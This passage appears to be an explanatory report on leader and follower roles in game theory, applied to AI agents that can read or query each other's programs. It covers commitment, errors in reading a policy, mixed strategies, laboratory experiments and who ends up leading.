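# Leader and follower roles among AI agents that can inspect each other

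## When does an agent gain by committing first?

AI agents have begun to buy services, exchange information and delegate work for people and companies, and two agents that meet often serve different owners. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a client that hires another company's agent to do its shopping. The agent might favour its provider's products over better ones, and the client may be unable to inspect how it chooses. Inspection is conceivable, though, because an agent is software. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that one agent could in theory read another's code, or run it many times on different inputs to find out what it does, though they knew of no practical applications yet. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes full transparency between programs as something that humans cannot have with one another.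 Real access is usually partial. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that others can query without seeing its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

In the simplest case, one agent can read the other's policy, meaning the whole rule it uses to pick actions, and nobody can read the reader's. In many games the agent being read does better than the reader, even though the reader has more information, because the reader has to adapt to whatever the other agent has settled in advance.

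Economists first studied the effect among firms. In the standard example, which *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses to introduce the subject, two firms sell the same good and compete on quantity. If one firm can fix its output before the other decides, it can earn more than if both decided at once, because its rival then faces a partly filled market and produces less. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published it in 1934.

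The rest of the analysis uses a few terms, most of which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) define in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing among one's actions. It is pure if it selects one action with certainty and mixed if it selects at random with set probabilities, in which case players judge it by its average payoff. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

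A player commits by fixing a strategy that it can no longer change, whatever the other player does. The leader commits first, and the follower learns something about the leader's strategy before choosing a response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the commitment that gives it the highest payoff, knowing that the follower will best-respond. The first-mover advantage is the extra payoff a player gets from leading rather than choosing at the same time as the other player.

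### The press-or-hold game

A game between two players, Row and Column, with two actions each is enough to show all this. Row can press or hold, and Column can yield or stand. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column yields | Column stands |
|---|---|---|
| Row presses | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Row holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The payoffs come from an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which Turocy (2016) works through by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The players could be two sellers in the same market, where pressing means flooding the market and yielding means selling less to make room for the other seller.

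If both choose at once, Row holds. Whatever Column does, Row gets one point more by holding than by pressing (6 against 5 if Column yields, 4 against 3 if Column stands). Column can work out that Row will hold, so it stands, which gets it 4 points rather than the 3 it would get by yielding. Each gets 4, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose Row leads by committing to a single action that Column sees. If Row commits to hold, Column stands and Row gets 4, as before. If Row commits to press, Column gets 2 for yielding and 1 for standing, so it yields and Row gets 5. Row therefore presses, and its first-mover advantage is one point. Row would never press in simultaneous play, because pressing helps Row only by changing what Column does.

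Row gains by committing to press only if it can no longer hold. Merely announcing that it will press does not help, because if Column believed the announcement and yielded, Row would do better to hold and collect 6. As Conitzer points out, the follower foresees this and ignores the announcement.

Row can do better still if it can commit to pressing with a fixed probability *p*. Column's average payoff is then 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* from yielding and *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p* from standing, so yielding is at least as good as standing once *p* reaches one half. While Column yields, Row's average payoff is 5*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − *p*. This falls as *p* rises, so Row should press as rarely as it can without making Column stand. Row therefore presses half the time, which gives Row an average of 5.5 and Column an average of 2.5.

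If Row presses exactly half the time, Column is indifferent between yielding and standing. Row averages 5.5 if Column yields, but only 3.5 if Column stands. Row can avoid this risk by pressing 51 per cent of the time. Column then gets 2.49 from yielding and 2.47 from standing, so it yields, and Row gets 5.49, only 0.01 less. Conitzer analyses effectively the same game, with three points subtracted from each of Row's payoffs, and gets the matching values of 1, 2 and 2.5.

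All of this depends on Column seeing the odds but not the result of the draw. If Row tosses a coin and Column learns the result before choosing, then half the time Column sees a press and yields, which gives Row 5, and half the time it sees a hold and stands, which gives Row 4. Row averages 4.5, less than it gets by always pressing. Conitzer, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld, stress that randomising over visible actions never helps a leader. The follower responds to each action separately, so the leader does at least as well by always choosing the best one. Randomising can help only when the follower has to choose a single response to the whole mixture.

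Software can meet this condition. If Row's program calls a random number generator at the moment of acting, a reader of the code can see the rule but not the number that will be drawn. The condition fails if the code also contains the generator's seed, because the reader can then compute the number. Similarly, a language model has the kind of odds the theory needs if it samples its words at random, but if it always outputs the most likely word, a reader with its weights and prompt can work out its action.

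A follower can also learn the odds of a leader's actions from a long record of past behaviour, without inspecting the leader. The theory entered security work this way, where a defender spreads guards over targets and an attacker watches before striking. Conitzer (2016) observes in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that such a defender can build a reputation for certain odds, but only over courses of action that the attacker can tell apart. The defender therefore cannot commit in this way to what it does out of sight.

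### Games in which the leader loses

Committing first is a disadvantage in matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, and the first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they differ. When both choose at once, the equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time, and each averages zero. If the first player has to show its coin before the second chooses, the second always shows the opposite side, so the first loses a point every round.

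Here an agent that can read the other's policy wins if the policy reveals the next action. If the policy reveals only that the other agent shows heads half the time, the reader learns nothing it can use, and both average zero. Conitzer similarly notes that in rock-paper-scissors it is foolish to commit openly to rock but harmless to commit to playing each move a third of the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, committing to the best odds neither helps nor hurts.

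Committing to a mixed strategy often helps the leader. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that in a finite two-player game, a leader who commits to its best mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This is because the leader can commit to its own strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. Another commitment may give it a higher payoff. The argument fails if the leader can commit only to a single action, because its equilibrium strategy may be mixed, as in matching pennies.

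If the follower may break ties between its best replies either way, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. Von Stengel and Zamir show that this interval is at least as good for the leader as the range of its equilibrium payoffs. In most games the interval is a single number, because a leader can usually break a tie by shifting its odds slightly, as Row does with 51 per cent. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), the published version of the work, also covers the exceptional games.

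The theorem extends to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from odds that both players know and tells each player only its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. A traffic light works roughly like this. Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a simple proof. Finding the best correlated equilibrium for the leader means maximising the leader's payoff on the condition that both the follower and the leader want to obey. A leader that can commit doesn't need the conditions on itself. Dropping conditions can never lower a maximum, and with two players the leader can reach the resulting maximum with an ordinary mixed strategy. In the press-or-hold game, Row would disobey any advice to press, so the only correlated equilibrium is hold and stand, which gives the leader 4, compared with 5.5 from committing.

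The theorem does not hold with three or more players. It compares leading only with simultaneous play, so an agent cannot use it to work out whether following would be better still. It also does not rule out losses for the follower. Column's payoff falls from 4 to 2 when Row commits to press, and to 2.5 when Row commits to odds.

The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs. To find its best commitment, it works out, for each of the follower's actions, the best odds that make that action a best response, then compares the results. Row can get 5.5 by making Column yield, or 4 by making Column stand. Conitzer notes that a computer can do this efficiently even in large two-player games. But a small misjudgement can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. If Row presses exactly half the time and Column is slightly more inclined to stand than Row supposes, Row's payoff drops from 5.5 to 3.5.

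The follower may also decline to best-respond. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had forty economics students in Berlin play a game with the same structure as the press-or-hold game, in which the follower saw the leader's action perfectly. In the first round, fifteen of the twenty leaders chose the equivalent of pressing, and all fifteen followers yielded. In the second round, seventeen leaders pressed and two followers refused to yield. Each of the two gave up 1.60 of a possible 2.40 to cut the leader's payoff from 4.80 to 1.60. Later some leaders stopped pressing, which Huck and Müller attributed mostly to boredom. Refusals at this rate do not remove the leader's advantage, because in both games pressing beats holding as long as fewer than half of the followers refuse.

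### What "moving first" runs together

In everyday use, "moving first" combines four conditions: the leader settles its strategy earlier, the leader cannot change it afterwards, the follower can see it, and both sides know that the other three conditions hold. When one agent can read another's code, only the third condition is certain, though it is easy to assume the others.

Timing by itself does nothing. Suppose that Row chooses in the morning, and Column chooses in the afternoon without having learned anything of Row's choice. Column's problem is the same as in simultaneous play, and the two end at hold and stand. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, set out to separate the assumption that somebody moves first from the assumption that the other side observes the move perfectly, and found that even slight errors of observation can remove the advantage, though that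 result has important exceptions. The order of the actions themselves matters less than one might think. If Row's owner fixes the program on Monday, Column reads it on Tuesday and yields, and the program presses on Wednesday, then Row has led although it acted last. What has to come first is the policy. (A program can also make its action depend on what Column does, which gives the leader further powers.)

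Inspection provides varying degrees of visibility. Reading the leader in full may reveal more than the leader would like, such as the seed of its random number generator. A follower that can only query the leader sees samples of its behaviour and has to estimate the odds of each action from them.

Whether an agent gains by committing first also depends on whether it knows that the other agent will see the commitment. In the model in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), chance decides whether the attacker will see the defender's odds, and the defender has to commit without knowing the outcome. If the attacker is certain to see them, this is the ordinary Stackelberg model. The press-or-hold game gives a simple threshold for the cases in between. Row commits to a single action without knowing whether Column will look. If Column looks, pressing earns Row one point more than holding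 (5 against 4). If Column does not look, pressing earns Row one point less than holding, whichever action Column takes. So Row should press only if it thinks Column is more likely than not to look. If Column reads Row's program in secret while Row believes it won't, Column will find a program that holds. Row's owner therefore has reason to publish the code and make sure that Column has opened it.

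Column also needs to know that the policy it has read will still be in force when Row acts. Huck and Müller recall Thomas Schelling's two conditions from 1960 for a useful commitment: it must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* repeats the familiar example of two drivers heading straight for each other, where one meets both conditions by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Reading an agent's code lets Column learn of the policy but doesn't make the policy irreversible. The agent's owner may later replace the program, run a different copy from the one it showed, or keep a model's weights the same and change its instructions.

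Suppose that Row shows Column a program that always presses, but that with probability *q* Row's owner can swap it unseen after Column has chosen. Given the chance, the owner will swap in a program that holds, since holding pays 6 instead of 5 if Column yields, and also pays more than pressing if Column stands. A Column that knows *q* therefore in effect faces a Row that presses with probability 1 − *q*, and it yields as long as *q* is no more than one half. Row then averages 5 + *q*, so a little doubt helps Row, because it has the same effect as a mixed strategy. If *q* is above one half, Column stands and Row averages 3 + *q*, which is less than the 4 it gets in simultaneous play unless the swap is certain. Column can thus tolerate considerable doubt in this game, but it would need better assurance in a game where the follower loses more by yielding to a false commitment.

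A leader can also make a partial commitment. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a fishing company whose rivals can count the boats it sends out but cannot see the catch, so the company commits only to a maximum catch. In the paper's model, the leader publicly chooses one of several sets of actions, then picks an action from that set while the follower moves. If the sets divide the leader's range into separate intervals, its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and what it would get with none. With other divisions, it can fall below what it would get with none. In one example with two firms, the leader would earn 0.40 with full commitment and about 0.12 with none. If it must promise a quantity either inside or outside a certain low range, it earns about 0.08 in one equilibrium. If it promised to stay outside the range,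 the follower would expect a very small quantity and produce a great deal, so the leader promises the low range and produces the most that range allows. An owner whose agent's code rules out only some actions therefore cannot assume that this partial commitment is better than none.

An agent's commitment needs something besides inspection to make it irrevocable. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that written instructions and agreements cannot by themselves make an agent comply. In their design, the agent runs inside a closed program, the Airlock, through which all its actions pass. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the agreed terms, and the Airlock blocks any action whose proof fails. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation, which verifies what software is running on a machine, to confirm that the Airlock is the one they agreed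 on. They still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools that the agent uses, but they do not have to trust the agent or read its code. If the terms forbade Row to hold, Column could safely yield without reading Row's code. To bind Row to choosing its action with fixed probabilities instead, the two sides would also need a source of random numbers that Row could not tamper with and Column could not see in advance.

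## Does a small reading error destroy the leader's advantage?

In the press-or-hold game, Row earns 5 by committing to press, because Column reads the commitment correctly and yields. But Column may misread the commitment because it tested Row's model on too few inputs, looked at an old version of the program or misunderstood the code. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell proved that Row loses its entire advantage even if Column is wrong only once in a hundred readings, provided that both players use pure strategies.

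Suppose Column gets a reading of Row's program, either "press" or "hold", that is wrong with probability *e* whatever the program, and both players know *e*. Then there is no equilibrium in which Row presses and Column yields. In equilibrium Column's expectations are correct, so Column would be certain that Row presses. It would yield after a "press" reading, and it would also yield after a "hold" reading because it would attribute that reading to error. But if Column yields after every reading, Row does better by choosing a program that holds, which earns 6 instead of 5.

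Holding passes the same test. If Column expects Row to hold, it treats any "press" reading as an error and stands. Row then gets 4 by holding and would get only 3 by pressing, so it holds. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is hold and stand, which is also the outcome of simultaneous play. Row's choice is still as irrevocable as before, but Row now prefers to commit to holding.

This argument does not depend on the size of *e*. Row gets 5 with perfect reading and 4 with one error in a million. The general theorem, as Huck and Müller state it, is that the game with errors has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as the simultaneous game. This requires every reading to be possible whichever program Row chose, so that Column can always attribute an unexpected reading to error. It also requires Column to have a single best response to each program. If Column got 2 points against a pressing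 Row whether it yielded or stood, it would lose nothing by standing after a "hold" reading, and the prospect of Column standing could keep Row pressing.

The effect of reading errors depends on which program Column misreads. Suppose Column sometimes misreads a pressing program as "hold" but never misreads a holding program as "press". A "press" reading then proves that Row is pressing, so Column yields to it. Hold and stand is no longer an equilibrium, because Row would do better to press. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, which pays Row about 4.95 when *e* is 0.05. If Column makes only the opposite mistake, a "hold" reading proves that Row is holding, so Column stands after it. Press and yield is then an equilibrium and pays Row the full 5. But hold and stand is also an equilibrium, because a Column that expects Row to hold can dismiss a "press" reading as an error. Row's owner therefore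 has good reason to seek a certificate that only a pressing program can obtain, since this would rule out hold and stand.

### Equilibria in which the leader randomises

Bagwell's conclusion depends on Column being certain of Row's choice. If Row's owner draws the program at random and in private, Column cannot be certain, and its readings become useful again. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when errors are rare. Bagwell had already derived the mixed equilibria of his example, but he based his conclusion on the pure one.

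Suppose that readings are wrong 5 per cent of the time and Row presses 95 per cent of the time. In 10,000 encounters, Row presses 9,500 times and holds 500 times. Column gets 950 "hold" readings, of which 475 are misread presses and 475 are correct. Column is indifferent between yielding and standing when Row is equally likely to have pressed or held, so after a "hold" reading it is willing to do either. A "press" reading is almost always right (9,025 times out of 9,050), so Column yields after it.

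Row must also be willing to randomise. Pressing costs Row one point whatever Column does, and Row gains two points when Column yields instead of standing. Row is therefore indifferent if pressing raises the chance that Column yields by exactly one half. Let *y* be the probability that Column yields after a "hold" reading. Pressing instead of holding raises the chance of a "press" reading from *e* to 1 − *e*, so it raises the chance of yielding by (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *y*). Setting this equal to one half gives

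*y* = (1 − 4*e*) / (2(1 − 2*e*)).

At 5 per cent, *y* is about 0.44. Row's average payoff is 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or about 4.94.

In the other mixed equilibrium, Row presses only with probability *e*. Now the "press" readings are half true and half false. Column yields after them with probability 1/(2(1 − 2*e*)) and always stands after "hold" readings. Row averages 4 + *e*/(1 − 2*e*), or about 4.06 at 5 per cent. Turocy calls the two mixed equilibria high-commitment and low-commitment. With a 5 per cent error rate, the game's three equilibria are:

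| Equilibrium | Row presses | Column yields after "press" | Column yields after "hold" | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and stand | never | never | never | 4 | 4 |
| Low-commitment | 5% | 56% | never | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| High-commitment | 95% | always | 44% | 4.94 | 2.05 |

As errors become rarer, the high-commitment payoff approaches 5 and the low-commitment payoff approaches 4. As errors become more common, the two payoffs move towards each other and meet at 4.5 when *e* reaches one quarter. Between one quarter and three quarters, only hold and stand remains, because even a Column that believed every reading would not respond to Row's program often enough to make up for the point Row gives up by pressing. Above three quarters, readings are wrong so often that Column can reverse them. The one-quarter limit depends on these payoffs, and a leader that gave up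 less by pressing, or gained more when the follower yielded, could tolerate more frequent reading errors.

In the high-commitment equilibrium, only Column's response to "hold" readings keeps Row to its odds of pressing. Row does better if it can commit to those odds and Column can read them exactly, even if Column also gets an error-prone reading of the action drawn. Row should then press with probability 1 − *e*, which is just enough to make Column yield after either reading. Row's average payoff is 5 + *e*, or 5.05 when *e* = 0.05. It now rises with the error rate, from 5 when Column sees the action perfectly to 5.5 when the reading is no better than a coin toss.

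Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie (2022), in *2×2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations*, analyse this arrangement for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They show that seeing the draw with some errors never hurts the follower, and helps only if the game's sole equilibrium in simultaneous play is mixed. The follower's payoff lies between what it would get without seeing the draw and what it would get by seeing it perfectly. In matching pennies, the leader loses one point a round if the follower sees the draw perfectly, and 0.9 if the follower misreads it 5 per cent of the time.

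An owner therefore needs to know what the other agent may misread. Bagwell's problem arises if the agent may misread the policy itself, but the leader keeps its advantage if the agent reads the policy correctly and errs only about the random draw.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The leader's advantage may be nearly a full point, almost nothing or nothing, depending on which of the three equilibria the players reach. Van Damme and Hurkens saw no good reason to consider only pure strategies. They proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the high-commitment equilibrium. Their theory combines elements of two earlier ones, one by John Harsanyi alone and one by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

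The case for hold and stand is also strong, because it is the game's only strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would definitely lose by changing strategy alone (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997, *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*). In the high-commitment equilibrium, Row is indifferent between pressing and holding, and Column is indifferent after a "hold" reading, yet both must randomise at exactly the right odds.

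Oechssler and Schlag asked where populations of leaders and followers would end up if they adapted over time instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium. They began with processes in which successful strategies spread smoothly, such as the well-known replicator dynamic, where a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With perfect observation, these processes favour the Stackelberg outcome. With errors, every population that starts near enough to hold and stand converges to it, and the region of such starting points does not shrink to nothing as errors become rare. Populations near the high-commitment equilibrium stay near it under the standard replicator dynamic but need not settle on it, although they do settle under a slightly adjusted version.

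Their second model has finite populations whose members imitate or best-respond in discrete steps and occasionally try something at random. If each population has more than 1/*e* members (more than 20 at a 5 per cent error rate) and random trials are very rare, the populations spend nearly all their time at hold and stand. In populations this large, a single pressing leader is rarer than a misread holder, so followers still do best to ignore "press" readings, and the lone presser gives up. For any fixed population size, though, this argument fails if errors are rare enough.

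Only the continuous best-response dynamic clearly favoured the leader. In this process, a small fraction of an infinite population switches at each instant to the best response to the other side's exact current mix of strategies. As errors become rare, nearly every starting point leads to the high-commitment equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag considered this process somewhat unrealistic, because players who meet only a limited number of opponents cannot know the exact mix. AI agents might come closer to knowing it if they could inspect all the programs in circulation. If owners instead copied whichever program earned most last month, the process would be closer to the imitation models, in which the leader's advantage tends to disappear.

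In another reply to Bagwell, *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) question whether followers are ever as certain as his argument requires. They observe that in a pure-strategy equilibrium the follower learns nothing from looking, because it already knows what the leader does. In practice a follower will have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They argue that even the slightest doubt gives the follower a reason to look, so commitment can still benefit the leader. That holds if the reading is exact. In the press-or-hold game with errors, the doubt has to be larger than the error rate. Suppose readings are wrong 5 per cent of the time. If Column initially thinks Row is 99 per cent likely to press, a "hold" reading lowers the figure only to about 84 per cent, and Column still yields. If it starts at 90 per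 cent, the same reading lowers the figure to about 32 per cent, and Column stands.

Mistakes by the leader can create enough doubt for Column to rely on its reading. Suppose that Row's owner deploys the wrong program with probability *t*, and that Column reads the program actually deployed. If *t* is greater than the reading error rate *e* (and both are below one half), a surprising reading is more likely to come from a deployment mistake than from a reading error, so Column should believe every reading, whatever it thinks the owner intended. As long as *e* is below one quarter, the owner does best to press, so the pair "hold and stand" is no longer an equilibrium. With 10 per cent deployment mistakes and 5 per cent reading errors, Row averages 4.82. Oechssler and Schlag credit Birgit Adolph with the general result that mistakes of this kind restore commitment, which dates from 1996. Similarly,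 *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of looking can remove the leader's advantage in many standard games, and that less than fully rational play restores it.

The leader's position is less secure with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow several leaders and several followers. They show that for generic payoffs, which exclude special cases such as exact ties, at least one subgame perfect equilibrium outcome of the game without errors survives approximately when errors are small. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player would best-respond at every point, even at points that play never reaches. Without errors, the press-or-hold game has one such equilibrium, press and yield, but larger games may have several, and a surviving outcome need not be the one that a particular leader prefers.

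Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found a setting in which mixed strategies do not restore the leader's advantage. Before the leader can act, it must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. No mixed equilibrium of the game with observation errors comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. An AI agent that must rent computing power from a supplier that sets the price might be in a similar position.

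### How people respond to unreliable signals

Economists have also tested the question in the laboratory, including Huck and Müller and, later, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) in *Noisy leadership*. Alongside their test with perfect observation, Huck and Müller ran two versions with errors. Each of these had twenty leaders and twenty followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The payoffs give the same equilibrium odds as the press-or-hold game. The leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite one on the outside, which was all the follower saw before choosing. The signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one version and 10 per cent in the other. A further session, with eleven leaders and eleven followers, ran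 for ten rounds at 10 per cent.

In the game's terms, the numbers of leaders who pressed were:

| Signal errors | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noticeable errors discouraged leaders from pressing at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but most learned to press. In the ten-round session, all eight leaders who had held in the first round pressed in the second, although four of them had just earned the highest payoff in the game. Play then moved back toward holding for a round before settling. The two leaders who still held at the end said holding felt less risky. Huck and Müller concluded that Bagwell's prediction fails for experienced players, and that leaders' choices in the final rounds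 were consistent with the high-commitment equilibrium.

The followers' behaviour fits that equilibrium less well. In equilibrium, they would yield after about 49 per cent of "hold" signals at a 1 per cent error rate and after 37.5 per cent at a 10 per cent error rate. By the counts in Huck and Müller's tables, followers in the sessions with errors yielded after roughly one "hold" signal in seven. They stood after only 16 of 212 "press" signals. Huck and Müller's explanation is that followers mostly took the signal to be the leader's action and responded accordingly, and that leaders learned to exploit this.

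Trusting the signal cost the followers very little. If every leader pressed, a follower who believed every signal would lose 1.60 marks each time a signal was wrong. The average loss would be 1.6 pfennigs a round at a 1 per cent error rate and 16 pfennigs at 10 per cent, compared with the 2.40 marks a follower earned by yielding to a press. Followers had little chance to notice such a loss in five or ten rounds. The experiment therefore shows that a leader can rely on followers who trust the signal, but it is weaker evidence about a follower that calculates exact best responses and knows that its opponent expects it to. Against a trusting Column in the press-or-hold game, Row gets 5 − 2*e* by pressing and 4 + 2*e* by holding, so Row does better by pressing at any error rate *e* below one quarter.

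### When the follower sees only part of the strategy

A reading can also be incomplete without being wrong. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the follower either sees the leader's action perfectly or sees nothing, and knows which has happened, while the leader knows only the odds. With their payoffs, if the follower sees the action at least three quarters of the time, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the leader commits and keeps its full advantage. If the follower sees it no more than two thirds of the time, the outcome is the same as when both move simultaneously. Between these two thresholds, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

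In the press-or-hold game, the threshold is again one half. Suppose 40 per cent of Column's readings fail, and Column knows which ones. If Column yields whenever a reading fails, Row gets 5 by pressing and averages 4.8 by holding, so it presses. Column cannot dismiss a "hold" reading as an error, because readings that succeed are never wrong. Row thus does better against a reader that fails 40 per cent of the time and knows when it has failed than in any equilibrium against one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time without knowing it. An inspection tool that reports "no result" when a reading is uncertain protects a leader's commitment better than one that reports a guess.

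Sometimes the follower can see certain differences between the leader's actions and never sees others, as with the defender who acts partly out of sight. Conitzer models this by sorting the leader's actions into sets, such that the follower can tell the sets apart but cannot tell apart the actions within a set. The leader can commit to odds over the sets. Within each set it will use only the actions that pay it most, since nobody would notice a switch. In Conitzer's example the leader chooses among four actions and the follower between two, with the leader's payoff first:

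| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, which is its best action whatever the follower does. The follower then plays B, so the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b half the time each. This makes the follower willing to play A, and the leader averages 6.5.

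If the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d, a promise to play b is worthless, because the leader would secretly play a instead. The leader can still promise that half the time it will play c or d. The follower wants to play A only if the leader is likely enough to play d. But if the follower always played A, the leader would secretly play c instead of d. The leader does best by playing a and d half the time each while the follower plays A and B half the time each. The leader is then indifferent between c and d, so its promise to play d is believable, and its average payoff is 3.5.

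The leader's loss when part of its strategy is hidden varies enormously between games. In some games Conitzer constructs, the leader gets almost the highest possible payoff if the follower can tell all the leader's actions apart, but almost nothing if the follower confuses any two of them. In others, the leader gets nearly everything if the follower can tell just two sets of actions apart. To see what is typical, Conitzer generated 1,000 random games for each combination of game size and number of sets. Most of the value of commitment came from moving from one set, where the follower can't tell any actions apart, to two. These simulations included a trusted mediator that privately recommends actions to both players, which gives the leader some extra help. Without a mediator, finding the leader's best partial commitment can be computationally intractable in large games, even if no set contains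 more than two actions.

In Conitzer's model, letting the follower tell more actions apart never hurts the leader. This is compatible with the result of Bizzotto and colleagues that a partial commitment can be worse than none, because the followers in the two models see different things. Conitzer's follower learns how often the leader uses each set of actions over time and then acts without seeing the current choice. In the other model, the follower sees which set the leader has chosen this time and responds to it, so the leader cannot use a mixture of sets to influence a single response. For an AI agent, the difference is between letting others study summary statistics of its past behaviour and letting them watch part of what it is doing now.

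## Who leads when nobody assigns the roles?

Textbook models specify the leader in advance, but when two agents meet in an open market, either could publish a fixed program first or wait to see the other's. In the press-or-hold game, Row wants to lead because leading raises its payoff from 4 to 5. Column wants to prevent this because following a pressing Row cuts its own payoff from 4 to 2. Which of them succeeds depends on what each learns about the other's timing and whether they can revise their early choices.

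### Choosing when to act

In 1990 the economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky let the players choose the order of play themselves. In one of their two models, which Lambertini (1998) sets out in *Time Consistency in Games of Timing*, each player first announces whether it will act early or late, and has to keep to its announcement. Both hear the announcements before anyone acts. Players who chose the same time act simultaneously. Otherwise the late player sees what the early player did and then responds. In the press-or-hold game, the announcements lead to these payoffs:

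| | Column acts early | Column acts late |
|---|---|---|
| Row acts early | 4, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Row acts late | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

If Column acts early and Row late, Column leads, but the outcome is still hold and stand. Row will hold whatever Column does, so Column stands and each gets 4. Column therefore acts early, because that guarantees it 4, while waiting never gets it more and gets it two points less if Row acts early. Row cannot lose by acting early either, so they both do, and the result is again hold and stand. The same happens if Row can commit to choosing at random with fixed odds, since Column would then get 2.5 as the follower, still less than 4.

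Column protects itself by giving up the chance to respond. Row has heard that Column will act without looking, so it knows pressing cannot make Column yield. An owner in Column's position could do the same by fixing its agent's program before Row's program appears and making sure Row's owner knows.

Hamilton and Slutsky's general result is that one player leads only if both the leader and the follower do better than in simultaneous play. When firms compete on quantity, this condition usually fails because the follower does worse. When they compete on price, it often holds because a leader that sets a high price lets the follower charge more too. Either firm may then lead, and the theory does not predict which. *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* tested the model in a laboratory and found that a substantial proportion of subjects chose to produce late where the theory predicts that both firms produce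 early.

Players may also regret the times they announced. In Lambertini's example, two firms each choose a quality and later a price. If they decide when to set prices before choosing quality, they may both opt to set them simultaneously. But once their qualities are fixed, both would do better to set prices one after the other. An announcement about timing therefore needs its own means of enforcement.

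Hamilton and Slutsky's other model has no announcements. Each player either fixes an action in the first period or waits for the second, and a player that waits sees any action the other has fixed. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) analyse this model in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*. Row now has to decide whether to press without knowing whether Column has already acted. If both wait, they hold and stand as in simultaneous play, which gives the following table:

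| | Column yields at once | Column stands at once | Column waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row presses at once | 5, 2 | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Row holds at once | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Row waits | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Column never scores less by waiting than by acting at once, and if Row presses at once, Column scores one point more by waiting than by standing at once. Column therefore waits if it sees even a slight chance that Row will press at once. Row expects this, presses at once and gets 5 points. In another equilibrium, Column stands at once, and Row waits and then holds. But Column has a reason to stand at once only if it thinks Row might wait and then press by mistake. Standing at once cannot deter Row from pressing at once, because Row learns of it too late.

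The number of periods also matters. Van Damme and Hurkens close with an example that is almost the press-or-hold game, and the same reasoning works in both. If there are three periods and nobody acts in the first, Row leads in the remaining two and Column gets only 2. Row is willing to wait for that, but Column does better by standing in the first period. Row sees this and holds, and each gets 4. In general, Row leads if the number of periods is even and gains nothing if it is odd. Software agents seldom face a known, fixed number of chances to commit, so the model gives no firm prediction about which of them will lead.

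### Choices that can grow but not shrink

An agent can add to the money it has spent or the goods it has shipped, but it cannot take them back. *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria* (Romano and Yildirim, 2003) studies such choices. Two players choose amounts at the same time, see each other's choice, and may then add to their own. Their payoffs depend only on the two final totals.

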